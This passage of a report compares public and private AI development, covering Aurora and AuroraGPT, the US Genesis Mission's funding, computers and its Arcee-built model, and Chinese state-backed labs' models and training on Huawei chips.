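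Scaling efficiency is easy to mistake for utilization, the share of peak speed a program achieves. Suppose one program achieves 40% of peak speed on 384 tiles and 36% on 12,288, while another achieves 10% and then 9%. Both have a scaling efficiency of 90%, but the first does four times as much work on the same machine. Vooturi and colleagues report no utilization, so a buyer can't determine from their result how much useful computation Aurora delivers. The result is also weak evidence about the whole machine, since 12,288 tiles are less than a tenth of it.

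### A week on the whole machine

Aurora's size can be compared directly with what DeepSeek needed. Allen and colleagues measured a typical peak of 420 trillion 16-bit operations a second on one of Aurora's GPUs. For all 63,744 GPUs, that makes

63,744 × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ = 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second.

Foreman reports utilization of 17–22% for the 20-billion-parameter model and 9–12% for the small ones. At 20%, Aurora would do 5.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Pretraining V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 39 times as much as AuroraGPT-7B, so the whole machine would need

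3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 5.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 610,000 seconds, or 7.1 days.

Training AuroraGPT-7B on the whole of Aurora would take a little over four hours. Argonne instead trained it on 64 nodes, or 0.6% of the machine, where it would take about a month at the same utilization.

Under other assumptions, a run of V3's size would still take days or weeks. At 9% utilization, it would take 16 days. Foreman does not state which peak speed the percentages refer to. Intel advertises about twice the speed that Allen and colleagues measured, and if Foreman used Intel's figure, the run would take three and a half days.

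*AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025) reports that AERIS, a weather model, sustained 10.21 exaflops on 120,960 tiles, or 95% of the machine. That is about 40% of the measured peak, and at that rate V3's pretraining would take less than four days. A language model would probably do worse, because AERIS has a different structure and Argonne designed a special way of dividing it among the tiles. A week of training would also involve many more failures than a short demonstration. Even so, 20% does not look wildly optimistic.

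The machine was therefore big enough, and a crude estimate suggests that a national laboratory could have bought the computation for about the same price as V3's. If Argonne received half of the $430 million that Congress gave the two leadership computing facilities in 2023, 7.1 days of that year's funding would be about $4.2 million, somewhat less than the $5.3 million of notional rent for V3's pretraining.

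Developing a model like V3 would take Aurora longer than a week, though. If the final run accounted for 10–23% of research computing, as it did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the work would occupy the whole machine for one to two and a half months and require people who knew how to use that time.

### Who gets time on Aurora

AuroraGPT has to share Aurora with other research projects. Researchers apply for time through programs such as INCITE, a yearly Department of Energy competition in which reviewers judge a proposal's scientific merit and whether its software is ready for such a large computer. AuroraGPT was one of 34 INCITE projects in Aurora's first year. Another 13 projects came through a second program, ALCC, in the first half of the year.

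If those 47 projects had shared the year equally, each would have had the equivalent of 7.8 days on the full machine. Real allocations vary, but an average share would barely have covered one run of V3's size, leaving almost nothing for experiments. Peer review spreads time on a public machine across many fields and gives the public some assurance that the time is well spent. But this process is a poor fit for frontier AI, where one team needs a large share of a machine for months and cannot say in advance which experiments will work.

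The preference for very large jobs creates another difficulty. INCITE expected software to scale to at least 20% of Aurora, or about 2,000 nodes. This makes sense for a simulation that no smaller computer could run. In pretraining, the simplest way to use more chips is to give each one a copy of the model and different text, then average the corrections they compute. Adding chips this way increases the batch, the amount of text processed before each correction. Up to a certain size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of corrections needed. Beyond that size, the extra text helps less and less, and training can become unstable.

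Foreman and colleagues complain that the 20% rule pushes AuroraGPT past this point. Engineers can avoid very large batches by splitting the model among more chips, but that requires more communication between chips and more complicated software. The runs in the table used 256 or 512 nodes, or 2.4–4.8% of the machine, for weeks at a time, which is almost the opposite of what the rule favors. Intel's scaling test doesn't resolve the batch-size problem. Its batches grew with the number of tiles, so a run could process text 29 times as fast without learning 29 times as fast.

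Still, up to August 2026, immature software seems to have held the project back more than having to share Aurora did, and the small budget left fewer engineers to fix it. Exclusive use of the machine would not have helped an 80-billion-parameter model that broke down within 14 steps, and the precision error would have wasted more computing time. DeepSeek also had to work around a chip's weaknesses, but it used Nvidia's widely supported software and could put a team on one problem for months. If Argonne solves its software problems, machine time will matter much more.

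### Scientific aims and company models

The intended results in Thakur's talk include datasets, training software, evaluation methods and "research grade" models that scientists can adapt. None of these required reaching the frontier, and Argonne did not set out mainly to compete with ChatGPT. AuroraGPT can fairly be credited for these results because they were among its declared purposes. But the project page also listed models with 400 billion or more parameters, so the scientific mission does not fully excuse stopping at 7 billion or 20 billion.

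AERIS, which simulates global weather, is better evidence of what the laboratory can do when the goal suits it. Its versions range from 1 billion to 80 billion parameters. ALCF's *AERIS Earth systems model pushes AI for science to new heights* reports that its forecasts remained stable for up to 90 days and that it was a finalist for a Gordon Bell climate prize.

The laboratories could turn to companies for general-purpose models. On February 28, 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems, in an event called an "AI Jam". OpenAI's staff helped in person. The scientists brought more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 answers. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, a researcher working with OpenAI's o3-mini-high derived an equation for a model of interacting magnetic spins that, by the researcher's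 account, nobody had solved before. The AI also made quite a few errors in the process.

Argonne also offers open models through its own computers. By September 2025 its inference service had about 30 models, including versions of AuroraGPT, and had handled 8.7 million requests. ExecutiveGov's *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* describes a 2026 version with models from Google, Meta and OpenAI alongside AuroraGPT. A scientist who wants help with code or a literature search has little reason to choose a 7-billion-parameter model from that list. The stronger case for AuroraGPT is that it gives Argonne's staff experience with pretraining and lets them study how scientific data affect a model, which they cannot do with a company's finished model.

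Thakur hoped that the Jam would also help AuroraGPT, because the post-training group needed more examples of scientific conversations. The scientists' questions would be useful for this, but Argonne would presumably need permission to train on the answers from the companies' models.

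## The Genesis Mission: government direction with company models

In the AuroraGPT project, a national laboratory tried to train language models itself. The Genesis Mission, a much larger American program, leaves most of the training to companies. The Department of Energy chooses the scientific problems and supplies data, specialists and laboratory equipment, while companies supply large language models and share the cost of new computers.

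President Trump launched the mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. According to the American Institute of Physics, Energy Secretary Chris Wright likened it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Those projects had goals that were easy to verify, a working bomb and a landing on the Moon. It will be harder to tell whether Genesis has succeeded because scientific productivity has no agreed measure.

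### How the mission works

Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. He used to run IBM's research division (Nuwer, *Darío Gil*, 2026), so he has managed AI research in a company.

The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version of a shared computing platform on one of them. The department chose 26 challenges, including fusion energy, new materials, the power grid and the records of eight decades of nuclear research. Some have numerical targets. For the grid, the department wants AI to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to improve cost and reliability by up to 10%.

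Two groups are building the platform, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*. The American Science Cloud connects the laboratories' computers, instruments and datasets so researchers can use them through one system. The Transformational AI Models Consortium writes software that many projects can share, such as tools for preparing data, evaluating models and coordinating AI agents. A separate Genesis Mission Consortium recruits outside partners. It had more than 340 members by July 2026, including 157 companies, according to Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026).

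### Nearly $9 billion in announcements

Five funding announcements between December 2025 and October 2026 total nearly $9 billion, but the sum means little because the announcements cover different kinds of support and may overlap.

| Date | Amount | Kind of support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | $320m | department research funds, some for older programs |
| March 2026 | $293m | department grants that teams competed for |
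| July 2026 | over $5bn | commitments by federal agencies |
| July 2026 | over $800m | partners' credits, model access, expertise and some cash |
| October 2026 | $2.4bn | partners' AI tools and computing credits |

The American Science Cloud received $40 million of the $320 million and the models consortium received $30 million, according to a partial breakdown by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood. Another $79 million went to SciDAC, a program that has paired scientists with computing experts since 2001, and $16 million went to DIII-D, an even older fusion experiment. At least $95 million, or about 30% of the package, therefore supported work that would probably have continued without Genesis.

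The $293 million paid for a competition. Small teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 to test an idea over nine months (Phase I), and larger teams for $6 million to $15 million over three years (Phase II). In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects. Universities led 168 of them and national laboratories led 87, according to TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐* (2026). In October it added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). If the July projects were all Phase I, they cost between $139 million and $209 million. That would have left $84 million to $154 million of the original $293 million, so at least half of the October money probably came from it.

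In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the mission. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, attributes the commitments to federal agencies, and more than a dozen agencies now take part in the mission. The commitments may not all be new appropriations, because an agency can commit money that Congress has already given it for related research. Even if all $5 billion were new, it would only match what Anthropic spent on short-term computing contracts in the third quarter of 2026.

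Most of the partners' support is in kind. Eleven partners promised the $2.4 billion, led by Nvidia with $1 billion, AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million, as Wilkinson reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) had described July's $800 million as a mix of computing, access to models, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. Microsoft, for example, promised $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and support, for a total of $60 million.

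A credit is worth less than the same amount in cash because recipients can't use it to pay a chemist's salary or buy a rival's chips. It also costs the donor less than its face value. If OpenAI spends 60 cents to provide a dollar's worth of service, as Anthropic did in 2025, its $200 million in credits would cost it $120 million. The cost would be even lower for a company with idle capacity. The credits are still useful to a scientist who would have bought the same service anyway.

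### Old money or new?

Lockwood alleges that Genesis began with no additional funding and that the department has been "recoloring" its existing budget. The executive order fits this description. It directed the department to identify computers the mission could use, including companies' machines, but did not direct it to buy any, and it made the platform deadline subject to available appropriations. A president cannot appropriate money, so the order could hardly have provided new funding.

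Lockwood alleges that the department relabelled existing programs to make up the $320 million, but took the $293 million from the research budgets of various program offices and made those offices compete to get it back. Relabelling wouldn't change how much money scientists had, but the diversion would leave them with less. The evidence for relabelling is good, because SciDAC and DIII-D are older than Genesis. Lockwood presents the diversion only as a personal understanding of what happened.

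In an interview published on November 20, 2026, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Even if Gil is right, much of the $320 million could still be relabelled money. Comparing each program office's research budget before and after the March announcement would largely settle the matter.

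Moving existing money can be good management if the new projects are better. Lockwood worries that the order's list of priorities, which includes manufacturing, critical materials and semiconductors, leaves out basic science. Basic science has apparently not disappeared, since the October awards include an MIT-led project on the theory of fundamental particles. But the competition took up researchers' time. TechNews reports that it drew the strongest response of any single funding opportunity the department had offered, so a great many researchers spent part of the spring writing proposals. AMD expected funded projects to start in October, more than six months after the department announced the competition. That is a long wait for a nine-month project, especially compared with DeepSeek, where researchers could use the cluster without asking.

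Taking money from other programs, such as particle physics, makes the mission harder to expand because scientists will resist more each year. It does not change the mission's capability per dollar, since a reallocated dollar counts as much as a new one.

### Sharing a computer with its supplier

The department announced three AI machines in October 2025, a month before the executive order, and later made them part of Genesis. It is acquiring them in partnership with their manufacturers, which is quite different from how it bought Aurora and Frontier.

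| | Lux | Equinox | Solstice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Argonne |
| GPUs | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 100,000 from Nvidia |
| Main partners | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Nvidia, Oracle | Nvidia, Oracle |
| Who pays | the department and its partners | public-private, split unclear | public-private, split unclear |
| Owner | unclear | unclear | unclear |
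| Users | half Genesis, half AMD and paying partners | Genesis researchers | Genesis researchers, possibly industry |
| Planned date | early 2026 | first half of 2026 | none given |
| Status in late 2026 | running | no sign of operation | not running |

Lux is the only one of these systems with detailed public terms. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility operates it for the department, and AMD shares the investment. Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, describes the corporate partners as designing, building and co-financing the system while Oak Ridge provides the site. Who legally owns the hardware is unclear from this description. The $1 billion deal with AMD also covers Discovery, a later and larger supercomputer, so Lux's price per chip can't be compared with the $7,800 per chip that the department paid for Aurora.

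In return for its investment, AMD decides how half the computing time is used. It will use some for development and testing and offer some to partners, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours (hours on one eight-GPU server) over six months, enough to keep about 40 servers busy throughout. Genesis gets the other half, about 14 million GPU-hours a year. If the first year's 297 projects shared it equally, each would get the equivalent of about five GPUs running all year. This would be plenty for many scientific models but far too little for a frontier language model.

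Lux arrived quickly by government standards. When it was announced in October 2025, Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned to deploy it in early 2026. In July 2026, AMD described it as still under construction. It entered the world supercomputer ranking on November 16, and TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reported it open four days later, just under 13 months after the announcement and perhaps eight months behind schedule.

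Older machines took much longer. Oak Ridge's Summit took four years to build and cost $200 million, according to the local news site Oak Ridge Today, and Aurora took almost ten years to open. The best comparison is Discovery, because Oak Ridge announced it on the same day as Lux and is buying it as a traditional flagship machine. The business site Verdict reports that Discovery will be delivered in 2028 and open to its first users in 2029, more than three years after the announcement.

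Lux was faster partly because AMD was already selling the chips. It is also much smaller than Discovery will be. Its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 20 exaflops, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s and less than a quarter of El Capitan's. Colossus 2 is around 110 times as large as Lux. Lux's 4,000 chips took 13 months, which is also slow compared with the 122 days that xAI reports for the first 100,000 chips of the original Colossus.

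Equinox was supposed to be ready before Lux or at about the same time. In May 2026, gentic.news reported that workers were installing Equinox. But OLCF calls Lux the first major addition to the department's computing for Genesis, so Equinox evidently missed its date.

Solstice is not running. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* reported that it was announced without a completion date, and Argonne National Laboratory's undated *Next-Generation AI Systems* says Solstice and Equinox are both in the planning stages. Solstice's planned chips have apparently changed from Blackwell to Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin design. Under the later plan, it would reach 5,000 exaflops, or 50 petaflops per chip, which is plausible only for very low-precision arithmetic. On that measure, Solstice would be about 125 times as fast as Lux.

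If Nvidia and Oracle build Solstice as planned, the department would have a machine on the scale of the first Colossus. But Lockwood finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice or what research it is for. If Solstice's owner can sell most of its computing time to companies, the department may have little more than a commercial data center on its land.

### Genesis-Science-1

The department announced its first Genesis language model, Genesis-Science-1, on July 22, 2026. The American company Arcee is making the model, which will have open weights and roughly a trillion parameters (Arcee, *Genesis-Science-1*, 2026). Arcee found the computing power and is responsible for pretraining, post-training and preparing the model for release. Scientists at the laboratories choose problems, supply data and judge the results.

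Laboratories may want a model with open weights so they can run it on their own secure machines, adapt it to a narrow field, or keep the same version for years to let others repeat an experiment. A company can change or withdraw a model offered only as a service. An open-weight Chinese model would meet these needs more cheaply, but Arcee argues that an institution with sensitive work must also consider who trained a model and under which country's laws.

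The laboratories' most valuable contribution may be records of work that went wrong. According to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, the model will train in simulated research settings called workbenches, each containing the code, data, tools, logs and partial results of a real research project. For instance, the model might be given an old Fortran program and a simulation that stopped halfway, and have to decide which results to trust and whether to restart. To succeed, it must get from a plan to a finished report, change its approach when the evidence changes, and leave a record that another researcher can check. Scientific experts then judge whether the result is sound.

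This could be a good use of public resources. Companies can buy textbooks and papers, but they rarely see a national laboratory's failed runs. The department also already employs many of the scarce experts who can tell a sound simulation from one that only looks plausible.

Teams offering text or code for pretraining had to apply by August 14 and deliver the data by August 28, and the Department of Energy reviewed each application in five stages between those dates. Teams offering post-training material had 20 days between the two deadlines. Laboratories often need longer than that to establish who owns a dataset and whether export rules apply. The department expects new deadlines every three months, so slower teams can contribute to later models.

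Arcee is also building Genesis-Science-1 on the next generation of its Trinity models. The largest earlier Trinity model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, and Arcee reached that size in six months of increasingly large training runs. Much of Genesis-Science-1's general ability will therefore come from work that Arcee would have done anyway, which helps explain how the company could promise a trillion-parameter model within months.

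The computing would strain Lux. Arcee has not given the number of active parameters or tokens, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which also has more than a trillion parameters, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 17% of peak 8-bit speed, the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, the whole of Lux would need

9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.17 × 2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days.

Genesis has only half of the machine's time, so the run would take 66 days and leave none for the other projects. Lux also did not open until late November, so Arcee could not have released the model in 2026 if it had waited for the department's computer.

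Arcee planned to publish the weights, a technical report and demonstrations before the end of the year. The model seems not to have been released by early December, so nobody outside the project can compare it with V4.1-Flash or Claude.

Its cost is also unclear. If Arcee and its investors pay for the training, the department could get a capable model for little more than its scientists' time. Capability per public dollar would look excellent, but a measure of efficiency has to include what Arcee spent. A company that loses money on such a project may also not repeat it.

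### Other companies' models

Besides Arcee, Reflection AI has agreed to provide open models that the laboratories can customize. In return, it will use some of the department's computing as part of Genesis projects, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*. Reflection AI had not yet released a frontier open-weight model at the time, so the department was relying on a company's plans, much as it had with Intel's unfinished GPU. This time, however, it could turn to another supplier if the product disappointed. Reflection AI has since published its technical report on Beam.

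OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contribute through the consortium. Their best models are probably more capable than anything Arcee or Reflection AI will release soon, so a scientist who wants the best answer today has good reason to use them. But the laboratories cannot inspect or keep these models. Having both kinds of supplier seems sensible. It would have been very expensive for the department to build either kind of model itself.

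### What the department gives up

Under this arrangement, Arcee's engineers learn how to train a trillion-parameter model and the department's engineers mostly don't. AuroraGPT's rounding error was an expensive mistake, but Argonne's team learned something about low-precision arithmetic from it. If a company makes such a mistake on Genesis-Science-1, only the company's engineers learn from it. This may not matter while American firms are eager to help, but it would if the government later wanted to train a model on classified data that it could not show them.

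The laboratories still have other skills. Oak Ridge runs Lux, and ALCF's *Genesis Mission* describes Argonne staff helping to build the mission's shared tools for data, evaluation and scientific workflows. Staff who can evaluate models well also make the department a better customer, because they can tell when a company exaggerates.

The department's bargaining position is mixed. Teams that build their work around Microsoft's cloud will find it hard to leave when the free credits run out after three years. The $293 million competition also helped companies by requiring every large team to have an industry partner. But Lockwood points out that partners had to sign binding letters of commitment, whereas earlier competitions had asked only for statements of support. Competing suppliers also protect the department, as do open weights, since a laboratory could keep using Genesis-Science-1 even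 if Arcee went out of business.

Control over the schedule is probably the largest thing the department gave up. Under the older process, it could withhold payment until a machine passed its tests, and Intel took a $300 million charge after Aurora ran late. A supplier that pays part of the bill has less to fear from such penalties. AMD had its own reason to hurry, because it couldn't use or sell its half of Lux until the machine worked. Even so, Lux was months late, and the department seems to have had little power over when Equinox would arrive.

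### Results that anyone can measure

The mission's clearest result so far is a computer called Lux, which sustained 221 petaflops, about 70% of its peak, in the high-precision test used to rank supercomputers. The department can also count its projects and partners, but these are inputs to research and don't measure whether science has become more productive.

AMD offers an example of what might follow. Researchers cut the time needed to analyze a set of plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute, a speedup of at least 10,000 times. They used the older Frontier supercomputer, so the speedup did not come from Genesis's new machines or models. Most of the mission's own projects have barely begun. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* hackathon in mid-October 2026 aimed to help each winning team start connecting its work to the shared platform.

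The first systematic evidence should come in the spring of 2027. After six months, or nine with an extension, each Phase I team must provide a quantitative assessment of whether AI is giving it a real advantage, and the department will decide whether the team advances to Phase II. Because the teams will be assessing their own work with up to $15 million at stake, the reliability of the results will depend heavily on who checks them. The department had to advertise for reviewers in 2026. Lockwood thinks this was because most of the usual ones had applied for the money themselves.

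## China's state-backed laboratories beside its private ones

AuroraGPT and the leading American companies differ in their chips, software, pay and aims, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between them comes from public ownership. The comparison is closer to a controlled one in China, where state-backed and private laboratories recruit graduates of the same universities and American export rules restrict the chips all of them can buy. Both kinds of laboratory also face a national shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

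### Three public laboratories

Beijing's science commission and the city's Haidian District launched the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in November 2018. By 2021 it had helped researchers publish more than 1,470 papers, according to the Beijing government. It had about 100 employees in 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*.

In June 2021 the academy released Wu Dao 2.0, then the largest pretrained model in the world. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and was trained on 4.9 terabytes of images and text. The academy's chairman said it was an attempt to "create the biggest, most powerful AI model possible". But as *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* points out, a higher parameter count does not make a model better. Wu Dao 2.0 was also a mixture of experts, so its total size is a poor measure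 of the computation behind it. The academy has since given more attention to helping others, and Jiang (2024), in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools*, describes free models and tools it released to speed up the use of AI in China.

The governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018. MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab* reports that about 410 scientists work there in fields the Chinese government considers strategic. The laboratory is best known for its Cloud Brain computers. The first, in 2019, used Nvidia chips, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*. Peng Cheng built the second with Huawei and aimed for 1,000 petaflops, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020). Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023)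 reports that the laboratory chose Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chip for the third and planned for up to 16,000 petaflops.

The cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 had a peak speed of about 2,000 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. If Peng Cheng's figures use the same measure, it planned for Cloud Brain II to be half as fast as DeepSeek's cluster and for Cloud Brain III to be eight times as fast. It planned Cloud Brain II in 2020, four years before DeepSeek trained V3. A lack of chips alone therefore doesn't explain why DeepSeek, a hedge fund's laboratory, produced V3 and Peng Cheng did not.

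In 2021, Huawei and Peng Cheng used Cloud Brain II to train the first PanGu language models, the largest of which had 200 billion parameters. They formed a joint research team the following year, according to MindSpore's *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team* (2022). PanGu is now a Huawei product line, and the head of a Huawei laboratory explained the design of version 5.5 when Huawei Cloud introduced it in June 2025. Baidu has also used Peng Cheng's computers to help train language models, and MERICS reports that others use the computers to run DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips.

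Of the state-backed laboratories, Shanghai AI Laboratory has stayed closest to the frontier. It released its first InternLM language model in June 2023, then developed InternLM2 with the company SenseTime and two universities (Liu, 2024, *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM*). Its later models focus on science. Intern-S1, released in July 2025, beat Grok 4 and other private models in tests, according to TMTPost's *Shanghai AI Lab Releases and Open-Sources the First Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025). Intern-S1-Pro, released in February 2026, has a trillion parameters but uses about 22 billion of them, or eight of its 512 experts, for each token, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026).

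The three laboratories' budgets are unclear, so their capability per dollar has to be judged indirectly, from what their models can do and how the laboratories built them.

### How Shanghai's models score

The laboratory's next model, Intern-S2-Preview, has 397 billion parameters. *Intern-S2-Preview* (Bai, Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with private-sector models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The table gives the results, as percentages, on seven tests that outside groups designed, though the Shanghai laboratory ran most of the comparisons itself.

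| Test | Intern-S2-Preview | Alibaba Qwen3.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Moonshot Kimi K2.7-Code | Z.ai GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 89.8 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | 69.9 | 54.8 | 46.6 | 38.6 | 37.9 |
| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 87.9 | 91.8 | 90.3 | 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 61.6 | 43.6 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 62.1 |
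| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 67.4 | 51.3 | 64.0 | 66.3 | 77.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 49.1 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 52.0 |
| MolecularIQ (molecular structure) | 61.5 | 41.5 | 44.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 |

A public laboratory's model beat those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on six of the seven tests and fell 0.2 points short on the seventh. Only Z.ai's model was about as good overall.

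The comparison probably overstates how well Shanghai did against the private labs, though. It gives V4-Pro 46.6% on factual recall, while DeepSeek reported 57.9% for the same model at its highest reasoning setting. The private models had also improved a month later, when a newer version of V4-Pro scored 78.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 89.3%, although the test conditions may have differed.

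Intern-S2-Preview's largest leads are on specialized scientific tests. On a crystal-structure test, it scored 67.9%, while the best of seven rival models scored 16.8%. The laboratory created this test, which comes with 27,136 training examples, and general-purpose models have presumably had little practice at such a task. On SciCode and MolecularIQ, which outsiders designed, Intern-S2-Preview was close to GLM-5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both models. The laboratory's specialization may be very useful to chemists, but it has not produced a general lead in scientific reasoning.

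*Atria Dawn* (2026), the source of the September scores, presents another model, of the same name. The paper gives contact addresses at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Shanghai AI Laboratory distributes the model's weights. Atria Dawn beat the newer V4-Pro on 10 of the 14 tests for which both have scores, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 11 of 15. Against Qwen 3.8 Max it won six, lost six and tied one. Claude Opus 5 was well ahead of it on some of the tests closest to ordinary professional work, scoring 74.7% on SWE-bench Pro to Atria Dawn's 59.6%.

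### Starting from a company's model

Neither of these models is purely a product of public research. Atria Dawn starts from a 744-billion-parameter Z.ai model. GLM-5 is the same size, and Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) describes it as the top-ranked open-weight model when Z.ai released it in February. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* states that the Shanghai laboratory made the smaller, 35-billion-parameter version of its model by continuing to pretrain Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The 397-billion-parameter version is the same size as the Qwen3.5 model in the table, so the laboratory probably built it the same way.

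This saved a great deal of computation. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and learned from 28.5 trillion tokens, so pretraining it took about

6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 2.85 × 10¹³ = 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, that run would take 5.6 million GPU-hours, or $11 million at $2 an hour. If Atria Dawn started from GLM-5 or a direct successor, Z.ai paid for that run and all the experiments before it, so the Shanghai researchers' spending would be far less than the model's full cost.

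The state-backed laboratories' own contributions are still substantial. If Intern-S2-Preview started from the Qwen3.5 model in the table, Shanghai's training raised the SWE-bench Pro score by 18 points and the Terminal-Bench score by 16. Atria Dawn's gain is harder to judge. Atria Dawn beat Z.ai's own later model, GLM-5.3, on nine of 15 tests but trailed it by seven points on Terminal-Bench.

Some of the engineering is also good. Bai and colleagues use a small draft model to speed up the writing of practice answers in reinforcement learning. The draft model guesses the next four tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The chance that the large model keeps a guess equals the overlap between the two models' probabilities. For example, if the large model gives one word 60% and another 40%, while the draft model gives each 50%, the overlap is 50% + 40% = 90%. Reinforcement learning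 keeps changing the large model, so a fixed draft model would get worse at guessing, and the laboratory retrains it after every step. Bai and colleagues report that this made writing answers about twice as fast and training as a whole 1.7 times as fast, which implies that writing answers had taken about four-fifths of the training time.

The laboratory has also trained very large models, but *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that its trillion-parameter model is roughly level in general ability with an Alibaba model of 235 billion parameters. Within months, the laboratory's 35-billion-parameter model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, matched Intern-S1-Pro on several core scientific tasks. Adapting a good private model seems to have been a better use of the laboratory's money than building a bigger one.

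Atria Dawn's development also shows how a public laboratory can use AI to get more work done with a small staff. The team collected 769 task records from 56 participants, who had used AI on 96.5% of the tasks for which they gave a clear answer. They judged that a third of the AI-assisted tasks would have been impossible for them without it, though people are poor at estimating what they would have managed otherwise, so that share is uncertain. The logs are firmer evidence. Over four weeks, the median participant's agents went from taking 11 actions per human prompt to taking 28.5. Many of the researchers used tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, although Claude Code, at least, can also run Shanghai's own models. People still made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods, so a laboratory would need researchers with good judgment.

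### DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei chips

A state laboratory that adopts a private model still needs chips that can train it. *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) tested whether Huawei's chips can do this. The AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute ran the study, though it is unclear who funded it. The team post-trained DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascend 910C chips, the kind that Peng Cheng chose for Cloud Brain III.

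Training V4-Pro with existing open-source software achieved a utilization of only 11.67%. The team found that communication between chips took 52% of the time, mostly for combining partial results and passing data between groups of chips that held different layers of the model. Sending tokens to their experts took under 8% of the total because the links in Huawei's system are fast.

Another problem was V4's attention method, which reads only selected parts of a long text. The selection is irregular, so chips spend their time fetching scattered data. These operations took about a quarter of the computing time, yet kept the chips' arithmetic units less than 10% busy, compared with over 90% for ordinary matrix multiplication.

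The team raised utilization from 11.67% to 34.22% through software changes. It divided the model among the chips differently, coordinated the chips better with the ordinary processors that direct them, and used an AI agent to help rewrite the slowest pieces of code. DeepSeek achieved about the same utilization with V3 on Nvidia chips, though the models and chips are too different for the comparison to mean much. A machine with Cloud Brain II's planned peak performance would need 327 days to pretrain V3 at 11.67% utilization and 112 days at 34.22%.

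The team then specialized the models in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. V4-Flash's average score on four tests rose from 60.5% to 71.8%, and V4-Pro's rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

This is good evidence that Chinese researchers can adapt a very large model on Chinese chips, but it isn't evidence that they could pretrain one. The final stage of the team's training used only about 10,000 examples. If each had 10,000 tokens, one pass through them with V4-Pro would take about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly one part in 330,000 of the model's pretraining. The team also trained on specialist documents, which would raise that share. But a short run that starts from a working model gives faults much less chance to appear than pretraining does, because pretraining starts from random parameters and has to stay stable for tens of trillions of tokens. AuroraGPT's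 rounding error went unnoticed for 17,000 steps, and DeepSeek had to deal with sudden jumps in error while pretraining V4.

PanGu is more relevant here because Huawei and Peng Cheng pretrained it on Huawei chips. Shanghai's trillion-parameter model may also be relevant because *Towards AI4S 2.0* links it to a "domestic computing power base", but it is unclear from that phrase how much of the pretraining ran on Chinese chips.

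### People and ideas that moved to companies

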